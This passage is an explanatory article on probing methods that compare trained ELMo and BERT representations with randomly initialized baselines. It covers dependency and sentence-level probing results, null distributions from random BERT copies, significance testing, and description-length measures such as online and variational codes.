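The random BiLSTM misses 40.2% of the links and trained ELMo misses 23.0%, a difference of 17.2 points. BERT-large finds 22.7 points more than the random BiLSTM, but the study has no untrained BERT, so that lead combines the effects of training with differences in architecture, size and pretraining data.

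The random layer scores 33.0 points above layer 0, about two thirds of trained ELMo's 50.2-point gain. It scores 10.9 points above the linear chain, or 39% of trained ELMo's 28.1-point gain. The comparison with the linear chain is more informative about syntax, because much of the gain over layer 0 reflects only access to word order.

Hewitt and Manning conclude that a suitable linear transformation exists for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines". The UUAS results mostly support this contrast, but the random BiLSTM's correlation of 0.73 shows that it is overstated. Even with random weights, vector distances reflect tree distances to a considerable degree, partly because words far apart in a sentence also tend to be far apart in its tree.

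### Why trees leave a wider gap than labels

The trained LSTM layer beats the random one by 3.7 points at labelling dependencies and by 17.2 points at finding the dependency links. The two figures come from different text and different random networks, so their exact ratio means little, but there are good reasons to expect a wider gap for finding links.

When a probe is given two linked words, it can often predict the label from the words alone. If one is *the* and the other is a noun, for example, the relation is almost always determiner. A probe on layer 0 alone therefore gets 80.9% of the labels right. To rebuild the tree of a 20-word sentence, however, a probe has to pick 19 links from 190 possible pairs. Several nouns may be equally plausible partners for the same verb, and the probe can rarely identify the right one from the words alone.

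Hewitt and Manning trained a related probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, which is its distance from the root, usually the main verb. The probe picked the correct root in 54.3% of sentences using layer 0, 64.4% using the random BiLSTM and 86.5% using trained ELMo. Layer 0 can do far better here than in finding links because some words are likely roots in any sentence, but choosing between two verbs still requires context.

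Random LSTMs are also poorly suited to long-distance links. Their fading memory gives nearby words similar vectors, but the structural probe must place *chef* and *was* close together and *store* and *was* far apart. A single linear map can't easily reverse this pattern for some word pairs and keep it for others.

The form of the probe adds to the difficulty. The edge-probing classifier uses a nonlinear network, which can learn how particular combinations of words behave. The structural probe only applies one matrix to the difference between two vectors. Hewitt and Manning chose this form so that the probe couldn't simply learn to parse from any informative input. They expect a deep network would parse more accurately as a probe. It might also help the random BiLSTM more than trained ELMo and narrow the gap, but they didn't test this. The 17.2 points therefore measure how much pretraining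 helps when the whole tree has to be readable as distances, and a less restricted probe could give a different figure for the same two encoders.

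## How does pretrained BERT compare with randomly initialized BERT?

Hewitt and Manning measured how well BERT's vectors reveal parse trees, but they did not compare it with an untrained BERT. Other studies have made this comparison on different tasks. With plenty of labelled data, pretrained BERT beats a fully random copy on nearly every sentence-level task, often by more than 20 points. But the fully random copy is a weak baseline, since averaged fastText vectors also beat it on most of these tasks. In two smaller experiments from 2025 with 100 random copies, many layers of pretrained BERT did not score significantly higher than the random copies.

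### Ten sentence-level tasks with every weight random

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran Conneau and colleagues' ten probing tasks on BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. The probe received only the vector for the special marker that BERT places before every sentence, taken from one layer at a time. For the baseline, they set all of BERT's weights to random numbers, including the word and position embeddings, whereas Conneau and colleagues' untrained encoders had pretrained fastText embeddings.

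The paper reports each pretrained score and its lead over the untrained network, so subtracting the lead from the pretrained score gives the untrained score. The table shows the score from each network's best layer and includes Conneau and colleagues' results for averaged fastText vectors. Scores are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

| Task | Untrained BERT | Pretrained BERT | Gain over untrained BERT | Averaged fastText | Gain over fastText |
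|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 92.5 | 96.2 | 3.7 | 66.6 | 29.6 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 91.6 | −21.8 |
| Tree depth | 29.8 | 41.3 | 11.5 | 37.1 | 4.2 |
| Top phrases | 55.2 | 84.1 | 28.9 | 68.1 | 16.0 |
| Swapped words | 50.1 | 87.0 | 36.9 | 50.8 | 36.2 |
| Tense | 63.8 | 90.0 | 26.2 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| Subject number | 67.4 | 88.1 | 20.7 | 82.1 | 6.0 |
| Object number | 63.7 | 82.2 | 18.5 | 79.8 | 2.4 |
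| Replaced word | 50.6 | 65.2 | 14.6 | 54.2 | 11.0 |
| Swapped clauses | 50.3 | 78.7 | 28.4 | 54.8 | 23.9 |

The two gain columns differ widely for tense, where pretrained BERT scores 26.2 points above its untrained copy but only 0.9 above a plain average of word vectors. Most of the gain over the untrained copy therefore reflects knowledge that pretrained word embeddings also supply. On swapped words, the two gains are nearly equal because neither baseline does better than chance, so this result is much stronger evidence that BERT's layers learned something about word order.

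FastText's average over the sentence keeps some information about every word, while the marker's vector holds only what BERT's attention has copied into it. This may be why pretrained BERT falls 21.8 points behind fastText on word content. An average of BERT's word vectors would have been a fairer comparison, but Jawahar and colleagues didn't test one.

### Why untrained BERT knows the length but not the words

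A probe on untrained BERT picks the correct length bin for a sentence, out of six, with 92.5% accuracy, but it picks the correct word out of 1,000 with only 0.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 0.1%.

The marker is the same token in the same position in every sentence, so its own embedding contains no information about the sentence. The probe can use only what attention adds from the other tokens, and in an untrained transformer, attention does little more than average all the tokens.

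That average depends on sentence length because each length has its own mean position vector, and because an average of many unrelated word vectors has a smaller norm than an average of a few. A probe is trained on thousands of examples from every length bin and can easily learn both patterns.

The words are in the same average, but each one makes up only a small part of it. The task has 100,000 training sentences for 1,000 words, or about 100 per word. BERT's usual initialization also weakens each word's signal. It draws weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the two matrices in the attention step together shrink a typical vector to about 30% of its length. In a 20-token sentence, one word then contributes about 1.5% of the length of the marker's vector. Jawahar and colleagues don't state which distribution they used, so these percentages are only estimates.

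Length information reaches the marker through the average, so word information must reach it too. The probe therefore probably scored near chance because it failed to extract the words, rather than because they are missing. A probe with rescaled inputs or more examples might do much better.

Untrained BERT does somewhat better on tense (63.8%) and subject number (67.4%). This is likely because common words such as *was* and *are* shift the average in a consistent direction, and each appears thousands of times in the probe's training data.

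An average also ignores word order, and all twelve layers of the untrained network score between 49.9% and 50.1% on detecting swapped words. Conneau and colleagues' untrained BiLSTM-max did far better on this task, helped by its pretrained embeddings and recurrent design.

### The pattern across layers

Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. A pattern like this could come from the architecture alone, as it did in Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM.

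The results from untrained BERT largely rule that out. On eight of the ten tasks, its score changes by less than four points across the twelve layers. On swapped words, pretrained BERT's score rises from 50.3% in the first layer to 87.0% in the ninth, while untrained BERT stays at chance. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) also found little difference between layers when it applied the structural probe to an untrained version of multilingual BERT. That version, a random contextualizer, kept the pretrained word-piece and position embeddings, but its other weights were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

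Top phrases are an exception. The untrained score falls from 55.2% in the second layer to 43.3% in the ninth and 39.3% in the last, probably because each random layer blurs the differences between sentences a little more. Between the second and ninth layers, pretrained BERT's gain over the untrained model rises from 16.1 to 39.8 points, but its own score improves by only 11.8 points. The other half of the rise comes from the baseline getting worse, so a plot of the gain by layer would overstate how well BERT's middle layers do.

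On the object number task, untrained BERT scores 50.4% in the first layer and between 60% and 64% in all the others, so the first layer shows the largest gain from pretraining. A single failed probe run could have produced the low first-layer score, but the study reports no repeated runs that would help check this.

In the last layer, pretrained BERT predicts sentence length less accurately than untrained BERT. Its score drops from 96.2% in the third layer to 69.5% in the last, where untrained BERT scores 90.9%. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the model store more complex information at the expense of basic features such as length. Conneau and colleagues' trained encoders similarly lost information about word content.

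### Random word vectors in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues, whose information argument explained why random weights can be as informative as trained ones, also published results labelled "random" next to BERT's. These results come from fixed random vectors, one for each word type, with no transformer above them, so they show what a probe can do with word identity alone. They are easy to mistake for results from a randomly initialized BERT.

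The model is multilingual BERT, and each probe is the best of 50 multilayer networks for its input. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the vectors of two linked words. The table shows accuracy in five languages and the average over all eleven.

| Language | Labelled training words (tagging) | Tags: BERT | Tags: fastText | Tags: random vectors | Dependencies: BERT | Dependencies: fastText | Dependencies: random vectors |
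|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 98 | 98 | 87 | 91 | 88 | 68 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 92 | 85 | 70 | 92 | 84 | 56 |
| English | 203,762 | 95 | 90 | 83 | 91 | 78 | 68 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 92 | 95 | 80 | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 88 | 89 | 68 | 76 | 74 | 54 |
| Average of eleven | – | 92 | 91 | 79 | 84 | 79 | 63 |

On part-of-speech tags, BERT scores about 12 points higher than the random vectors but only one point higher than fastText. On dependency labels, it scores about 22 points higher than the random vectors and about 5 points higher than fastText. So fastText, which uses no context, has most of BERT's advantage over the random vectors on these tasks.

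Random vectors do worse mainly on words that were not in the probe's training data. Each of these words gets a new random vector, which carries no information about the word's tag. FastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of characters, so an unseen Turkish verb form gets a vector close to those of related forms. Ambiguity explains much less of the gap. In the Turkish data, knowing the word leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its tag, although such estimates tend to be too low for small datasets.

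A follow-up paper, *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), shows that a probe on random vectors is close in accuracy to a lookup table. Its simple dictionary, built from the training labels, tagged 86% of English words, 87% of Finnish words and 83% of Turkish words correctly, where the random vectors had scored 83%, 81% and 80%. Random vectors do not beat the dictionary on tags or dependency labels in any of the five languages where both figures exist.

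The same paper argues that tagging and dependency labelling are too easy to show what BERT encodes, and tests full dependency parsing instead. In this task, the probe picks each word's grammatical parent from the whole sentence. The score summarizes the accuracy of many probes, from those that can barely memorize shuffled labels to those that memorize them well. In English, BERT scores 0.57, fastText 0.40 and random vectors 0.39. FastText's advantage over random vectors almost disappears here, presumably because neither input contains the context needed to find the parent. BERT also leads clearly in Basque and Finnish and narrowly in Turkish. In Marathi, with only about 3,000 labelled words, it scores slightly below fastText.

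### Random multilingual BERT

A randomly initialized BERT should differ from random word vectors in at least two ways. It mixes in a little context, and it splits rare words into pieces. A word that is missing from the probe's training data may therefore share a piece, such as an ending, with words that are in it, and the probe can use that piece's random vector as a clue.

*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested two random versions each of multilingual BERT and the similar model XLM-RoBERTa on grammatical features of words. One version had only random layers, and the other was entirely random. Both clearly beat always guessing the majority class but scored far below the pretrained models.

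The study also perturbed the input sentences, for example by masking part of the context, but this changed accuracy on the random models by less than one percentage point. The probe apparently relied almost entirely on the word itself, as expected if an untrained transformer adds only a weak average of the sentence. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* warns that a random model can be a misleading control because a probe on it may pick up only low-level patterns such as word identity.

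Word identity helps a probe more for some languages and features than for others. *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages* (2020) reports scores for untrained models in five European languages, averaged over layers. A linear probe reaches an F1 of 0.60 on grammatical case in German but only 0.28 in Russian. On mood, it reaches 0.74 in German and 0.87 in Russian. A pretrained F1 of 0.80 would be far above the untrained score for Russian case but below the one for Russian mood, so the untrained score for one feature can't be used as the baseline for another.

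### One hundred random BERTs as a null distribution

None of these comparisons measures how much the untrained score depends on the particular random weights. If ten randomly initialized copies of BERT score between 60% and 75%, a pretrained score of 74% is unremarkable, even if the one copy a researcher tested scored 62%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this concern into a statistical test. The researcher draws B random initializations of the same architecture, trains a new probe on each and records the scores. Together they form a null distribution, the spread of probe scores that random weights produce. The p-value is

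p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1)

Suppose a layer of pretrained BERT scores 80%, and three of 100 randomly initialized copies score at least 80% at the same layer. Then p = (1 + 3)/101, or about 0.040. With four copies p is 0.0495, and with five it is 0.059, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold if at most four of the 100 copies score at least as high.

The added 1s count the pretrained score as one more draw. If pretraining made no difference to probe scores, each of the 101 scores would be equally likely to be the highest, so the pretrained score would be highest by chance with probability 1/101. Without the added 1s, a pretrained score above all 100 random ones would give p = 0, but 100 draws can't rule out chance completely.

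This also sets the smallest possible p-value. With B = 100 it is 1/101, about 0.0099, however far ahead the pretrained model is. With B = 20 it is 1/21, about 0.048, which is just low enough for a single test to be significant at the 5% level.

### Sentiment and part-of-speech tagging

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to BERT-base and 100 fully random copies on two tasks. The first task was to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. For each of 1,000 sentences, the researchers averaged the token vectors at each layer, then trained a linear probe on these averages to separate positive from negative. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, repeating this until every tenth has been tested.

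Every layer of pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies at the 5% level. That means that at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as pretrained BERT. The gap grew in the later layers, but not enough to reach significance.

For part-of-speech tagging, the researchers used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of annotated news text, and again trained one linear classifier per layer. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers scored significantly above the random copies. According to the paper, the other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the tokens themselves and is preserved by random layers.

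The sentiment result is surprising because, in the GPT-2 experiment by Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, random features did far worse than pretrained ones on held-out tweets. The tagging result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's 400-sentence sample, on which even layer 0 of the pretrained language model comfortably beat the untrained LSTM.

The architecture may account for some of the difference in tagging, because a random LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours far more than an untrained transformer does. The data may also matter, because news articles repeat names and phrases. If sentences from one article end up in both the training and test folds, a probe that only recognizes words will score higher than it should. The paper doesn't examine either possibility.

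### Do the small samples limit the conclusion?

Small samples make the scores noisy. An accuracy of about 80% measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. Some of this noise cancels because the pretrained and random networks are tested on the same sentences, but a gain of a point or two could easily go undetected.

The other is overfitting. Each sentiment probe trains on 900 sentences, each represented by 768 numbers. By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary can almost always separate 900 points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels. The probe's performance on new sentences then depends heavily on how training limits the size of its weights, and a poor setting could reduce performance with pretrained features as well as random ones.

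However, scarce labels alone should not hide the effect of pretraining, since pretrained encoders gained more over random ones in Zhang and Bowman's experiments when labels were scarce. If the sentiment experiment follows the same pattern, using 100,000 reviews would give more precise scores but might also narrow the gap between the random networks and the pretrained one. A learning curve with 100 random copies at each sample size would show whether the gap narrows, but neither task has one.

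Testing every layer also requires more random copies. With twelve layers and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 46% if the layers were independent, but it is lower because each layer builds on the one below. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value with 100 copies is about 0.0099, so no layer could pass. The researcher would need at least 239 copies.

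The tagging result must therefore rest on a more lenient threshold, which is a little awkward because the paper is named after a failure to correct for multiple tests. Its opening demonstration deliberately illustrates that failure. In a random BERT, some of the main directions of variation correlate with the sentiment of 300 sentences at p < 0.05, but according to the paper, these correlations should disappear after correction. Several neighbouring layers pass the tagging test, which is more convincing than if only one isolated layer did, but this is still weaker evidence than twelve separate p-values might suggest.

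### Significance and effect size

A score that is not distinguishable from random may still differ from it. A p-value depends on both the size of the gain and the spread of the null distribution, and B sets its minimum possible value. An effect size describes the difference itself. It can be the gain in percentage points or the gain divided by the standard deviation of the null scores, often written z. The following figures are invented.

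| Pretrained score | Mean of 100 random copies | Standard deviation of the copies | Gain | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 70% | 0.2 | 1 point | 5 | 0.0099 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.0 | 20 points | 10 | 0.0099 |
| 76% | 70% | 5.0 | 6 points | 1.2 | about 0.12 |

The first two cases have the same p-value, although one gain is twenty times the other. The third gain is six times the first but isn't significant, because random initializations vary so much. Dividing the gain by the spread doesn't show its size either, since a z of 5 can describe a gain of a single point. A reader needs the gain, the spread and the number of draws to tell these cases apart.

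In the tagging experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found much smaller effect sizes for BERT when the baseline was random networks than when it was the most frequent tag. For sentiment, the upward trend in the later layers is a reason to repeat the experiment with more reviews before concluding that pretraining added nothing a linear probe can use.

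## Can description length tell trained encoders from random ones?

The gains over random BERT come from fully trained probes, and accuracy doesn't show how much data or how complex a probe it took to reach a score. Voita and Titov measure that effort with codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A shorter codelength means the labels are easier to extract. In the first LSTM layer, trained ELMo has a shorter codelength than a random version on all seven of their tasks. But the size of the difference depends heavily on how they compute it, and random context often accounts for more than half of the reduction.

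### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Suppose Alice has a set of word vectors and the part-of-speech tag of each word, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. The uniform code uses only the number of possible tags, K, and takes log₂ K bits per tag, so with four possible tags each one takes 2 bits.

Alice and Bob can do better if they share a probe. The probe computes a probability for every tag from the word's vector, and a good code uses short codewords for probable tags. The total cost is

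L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct tag for vector xᵢ. A tag with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a tag with probability 99% costs about 0.01 bits. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of only 1%, that tag costs 6.6 bits, although accuracy counts this mistake like any other. The formula is also the cross-entropy loss that ordinary probe training minimizes.

Bob doesn't have the probe, however, because Alice needed the labels to train it. The codelength must therefore also include the bits needed to convey the probe. Otherwise a probe large enough to memorize every label would bring the codelength close to zero for any encoder that gives each item a distinct vector.

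On average, no code for the labels T can be shorter than H(T | R), the uncertainty about them that remains once the vectors R are known. If a trained and a random encoder both preserve the whole sentence, this minimum is the same for both, so any difference in codelength reflects how hard the labels are to learn from the vectors.

### The variational code

Alice could send Bob the probe's weights and then the labels. Sending hundreds of thousands of weights at full precision would cost far more than most datasets are worth, so the variational code sends each weight only as precisely as the labels require. Before seeing any labels, Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights, the prior. Training then finds a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that matter and wide for weights that don't. The codelength is

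L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far β has moved from α, and gives the number of bits needed to describe the model. The other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the probe's weights θ are drawn from β.

Suppose a single weight has a normal prior α with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the labels give no information about the weight, its posterior β stays equal to α and it adds no bits to the codelength. If the weight has to be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 3.3 bits. A probe with many weights that must be set precisely therefore has a long codelength even when it predicts every label correctly.

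Voita and Titov use a prior that favours removing whole neurons, so the probe also shrinks as it trains. On the first layer of trained ELMo, the probe for real part-of-speech tags kept 55 of 1,000 neurons in its first hidden layer and 35 of 1,000 in its second. The probe for the control task, which uses random tags, kept 272 and 260.

### The online code

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its training procedure and its random seed. Alice sends a small first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to code the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With S block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the codelength is

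L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^{S−1} log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data. The total then roughly doubles at each step, so a probe trained on half of the labels codes the other half.

In an invented example, 1,000 labels of four kinds would take 2,000 bits to encode under the uniform code. The probes for encoders A and B both reach 95% accuracy after training on all the labels, but B's probe learns more slowly.

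| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | A, bits per label | A, bits for block | B, bits per label | B, bits for block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.8 | 320 |
| 801–1,000 | 800 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Total | – | – | 540 | – | 1,060 |

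Accuracy can't separate the two encoders, but B's codelength is almost twice A's. Dividing the uniform codelength by each encoder's codelength gives a compression ratio of 3.7 for A and 1.9 for B.

The online code also has an implicit model cost, which is the total minus the number of bits the labels would have needed if Bob had the final probe from the start. If both final probes need 0.2 bits per label, or 200 bits for the whole dataset, the model cost is 340 bits for A and 860 for B.

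Zhang and Bowman made the difference between trained and random encoders visible by cutting the labelled data to 1%. The online code reflects the whole learning curve, so nobody has to choose a sample size, but the total code length depends mostly on the larger, later blocks unless the early ones take very many bits to encode.

### Codelengths for layer 0, random ELMo and trained ELMo

Voita and Titov's random ELMo keeps the trained layer 0 and uses random orthonormal matrices in the layers above it. The table gives codelengths in kilobits for layer 0 and for the first LSTM layer of both the random and trained versions.

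| Task | Online: layer 0 | Online: random | Online: trained | Variational: layer 0 | Variational: random | Variational: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |
| Dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 | 158 | 103 | 80 |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 40 | 34 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 411 | 306 | 228 |
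| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Relations | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

For part of speech, the uniform code would need about 11,300 kilobits to encode 2.07 million labels. Even layer 0 alone reduces that by 96%, to 0.22 bits per label, compared with 0.14 for the random layer and 0.09 for the trained layer.

Voita and Titov argue that codelength shows large differences where accuracy does not. This is partly because they report accuracy instead of error rate, and accuracies near 100% look alike even when one probe makes twice as many errors. For part of speech, the random layer's codelength is 1.5 times the trained layer's, but its error rate is almost twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%), so comparing error rates would have shown the difference just as clearly.

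Codelength is more useful when accuracy is higher on random tags than on real ones. On ELMo's layer 0, a probe reaches 96.3% accuracy on random tags and 93.7% on real ones, but the online codelength is 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The codelengths were less stable than their order, with the online codelength for random tags ranging from 275 to 438 kilobits. These checks all use trained ELMo, so they don't show how stable the codelengths of a random encoder are.

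The two random LSTM layers have almost the same codelengths, for example 294 kilobits each for part of speech and 1,081 and 1,074 for constituents. Trained ELMo's second layer has longer codelengths than its first on all seven tasks with the variational code, but slightly shorter ones for named entities and relations with the online code. Voita and Titov attribute the differences between trained layers to the training objective, which the random network never had. Zhang and Bowman's second random layer was clearly worse than their first at tagging, so the similarity between the random layers here may depend on the orthonormal weights.

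### Is random context closer to layer 0 or to trained context?

Voita and Titov report that the random model's compression ratios are closer to layer 0's than to the trained model's on every task. They conclude that random context gives at most half the gain of trained context. We can check this by dividing the random layer's improvement over layer 0 by the trained layer's improvement over layer 0, where a result below 50% supports the claim.

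| Task | Online, ratios | Online, bits | Variational, ratios | Variational, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 41% | 62% | 59% | 77% |
| Constituents | 6% | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Dependencies | 47% | 68% | 54% | 71% |
| Named entities | 30% | 38% | 36% | 46% |
| Semantic roles | 5% | 9% | 42% | 57% |
| Coreference | below 0 | below 0 | 36% | 41% |
| Relations | 43% | 58% | 43% | 51% |

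The claim holds for the online ratios in the first layer. It fails for the variational ratios on dependencies and on part of speech, where the ratio is 23.4 for layer 0, 41.4 for the random layer and 54.0 for the trained layer. Measured in bits, the random layer provides more than half of the saving on three tasks with the online code and five with the variational code.

Ratios favour the trained encoder because the codelength is in the denominator. Suppose that the uniform code takes 1,000 bits, layer 0 takes 100, a random layer 50 and a trained layer 25. The ratios are 10, 20 and 40. Compared with layer 0, the random layer saves 50 bits and the trained layer saves 75, so the random layer achieves two thirds of the saving but only a third of the increase in the ratio. Bits are better for dividing up a saving because they add up. Ratios are still useful for measuring the factor by which an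 encoder shortens the code, but a difference between two ratios is hard to interpret.

For part of speech and constituents, the online savings in bits agree fairly well with accuracy. Random context provides 62% of the saving for part of speech and 12% for constituents, compared with 68% and 16% when measured by accuracy. Measuring codelength doesn't remove the architecture's contribution, which is large for part of speech and dependencies on either measure.

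### The two codes disagree about random layers

Voita and Titov report that the variational and online codes agree. Their lengths are close for trained ELMo, differing by 10% or less in the first layer, but for the random layer the online code is longer on all seven tasks, by 23% for constituents and 19% for semantic roles. As a result, random context's share of the saving for constituents falls from 53% with the variational code to 12% with the online code.

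The probes themselves are a likely cause. For constituents, the variational probe tags 81.4% of the test items correctly from the random layer, while the standard probe, which the online code uses, gets 77.6%. From the trained layer, they score 86.0% and 86.4%. Semantic roles show the same pattern. The variational probes train for at least 200 passes through the data and use no dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). The standard probes use dropout and stop early once the loss no longer improves. Probes may need longer training on random vectors, in which case the online code makes those vectors look less useful than they are. Voita and Titov don't test this, but it would be easy to check by running the online code with longer training.

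Voita and Titov's statement that both codes are shorter for the random layer than for layer 0 is wrong for coreference. The online code is 65 kilobits long for the random layer and 60 for layer 0, even though the random layer's final probe is slightly more accurate. The extra length must therefore come from encoding the labels, either because the random layer's probe learns more slowly or because it makes more confident mistakes.

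In the second LSTM layer, the variational code for coreference is longer for trained ELMo (56.8 kilobits) than for random ELMo (54.3), while the online code is shorter for trained ELMo (55) than for random ELMo (65). The variational probe seems to cause this disagreement, since it reaches only 90.3% accuracy on the trained layer, compared with 92.2% for the standard probe.

### A codelength belongs to a dataset of a particular size

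Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength can rank the same encoders differently when the amount of labelled data changes. They plot a probe's loss on new items against the number of labels it was trained on. The online codelength of a dataset with n labels is roughly the area under this curve from zero to n, so when two encoders' curves cross, which encoder has the shorter codelength can depend on n.

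Their constructed example has the same structure as a comparison between random and trained vectors. Each input is a string of d bits, and its label shows whether a fixed but unknown subset of those bits has an odd sum. One representation is the label with occasional random errors, so it is useful immediately but never becomes perfect. The other is the raw string, which looks useless until the learner has somewhat more than d examples. The learner can then find the subset with simple algebra and predict every later label correctly. The noisy label is therefore better for a small dataset, but the raw string overtakes it as the dataset grows.

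Whitney and colleagues also found that the ranking of two layers in trained ELMo reversed as the dataset grew. They used the part-of-speech data and probe from Voita and Titov's experiments on control tasks. Layer 0 had a shorter description length than the first LSTM layer with 461 labels (885 against 1,009), but a much longer one with 474,838 labels (92,403 against 52,649). The smaller dataset alone would suggest that context makes tags harder to extract.

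They did not test an untrained encoder, but the same problem applies. With very few labels, nearly all of them are encoded with the uniform code or a poorly trained probe, so all encoders have similar codelengths. With unlimited labels and a sufficiently flexible probe, the codelength per label approaches H(T | R), the entropy of the labels given the representation. If a trained and a random encoder contain the same information, the ratio of their codelengths then approaches 1, provided that H(T | R) is above zero. The random layer's 294 kilobits and the trained layer's 192 were measured on about two million labels, and their ratio may not hold for another dataset.

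Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that start from a target loss ε instead of a fixed dataset:

- **ε sample complexity** is the smallest number of labels with which the probe's expected loss reaches ε.
- **Surplus description length** adds up only the loss above ε: SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε), where L(i) is the expected loss after training on i labels.

In the invented example, if the target is a loss of 0.4 bits per label, encoder A first reaches it with 400 labels and B with 800, among the sizes tested. Counting only the bits above 0.4 per label, A has a surplus of 220 bits and B has 660. More data would not change these numbers as long as the loss stayed at or below the target.

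For ELMo, with a target of ε = 0.1 in Whitney and colleagues' units, the first LSTM layer needed 237,967 labels and the second needed 474,838. Layer 0 did not reach the target even with all the data, and in that case the measure gives only a lower bound on the number of labels needed, not a ranking. This might often happen with an untrained encoder. The choice of ε also matters, because a lenient target could make random and trained encoders look equally good, while a strict one could be more than the random encoder can reach.

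### The choice of complexity measure can reverse a ranking

The variational code depends on a prior over the probe's weights. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that a researcher can always choose a prior that makes a preferred probe look simple. The online code needs no such prior, but it depends on the training procedure, as the results for random constituents suggest.

Their alternative is to train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. The best probes at each level of complexity form a curve, and the Pareto hypervolume is the area under it. This still requires a measure of complexity, and they tried several. For linear probes, they used the rank of the probe's matrix and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which reflects the overall size of the weights. For networks with up to five hidden layers, they shuffled the training labels and measured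 how many the probe could memorize.

The results for part-of-speech labelling show how much this choice matters. The random vectors again identify only the word type.

| Measure of complexity | English: BERT | English: random vectors | Marathi: BERT | Marathi: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rank | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Memorization of shuffled labels | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

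In English, BERT's lead over the random vectors is 0.28 by nuclear norm and 0.09 by memorization. In Marathi, the random vectors are slightly ahead by memorization. The two measures are used with different kinds of probe, but memorization also puts contextual vectors at a disadvantage. BERT gives every occurrence of a word its own vector, so a probe can memorize a different shuffled label for each. When all occurrences of a word share one vector, the probe can't do this, so a probe of the same design counts as simpler.

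Another weakness of the nuclear norm is that it depends on the scale of the vectors. If we multiply every vector by ten, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, so its measured complexity also falls to a tenth. An untrained LSTM could look worse than a trained one just because its vectors contain very small numbers, unless the researcher first rescales both.

### Bayesian evidence and pure noise

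Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let each encoder have the probe that suits it best. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all possible weights of a probe design P:

p(y | x, P) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

A very simple probe gives the labels a low probability because no setting of its weights fits them. A very flexible probe fits them with a few settings but has many others that fit different labels, which lowers the average probability of the actual labels. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength, and the variational code with the same prior and probe is never shorter. The researchers compare linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers, vary how strongly the prior favours small weights, and keep the combination with the highest evidence for each set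 of vectors.

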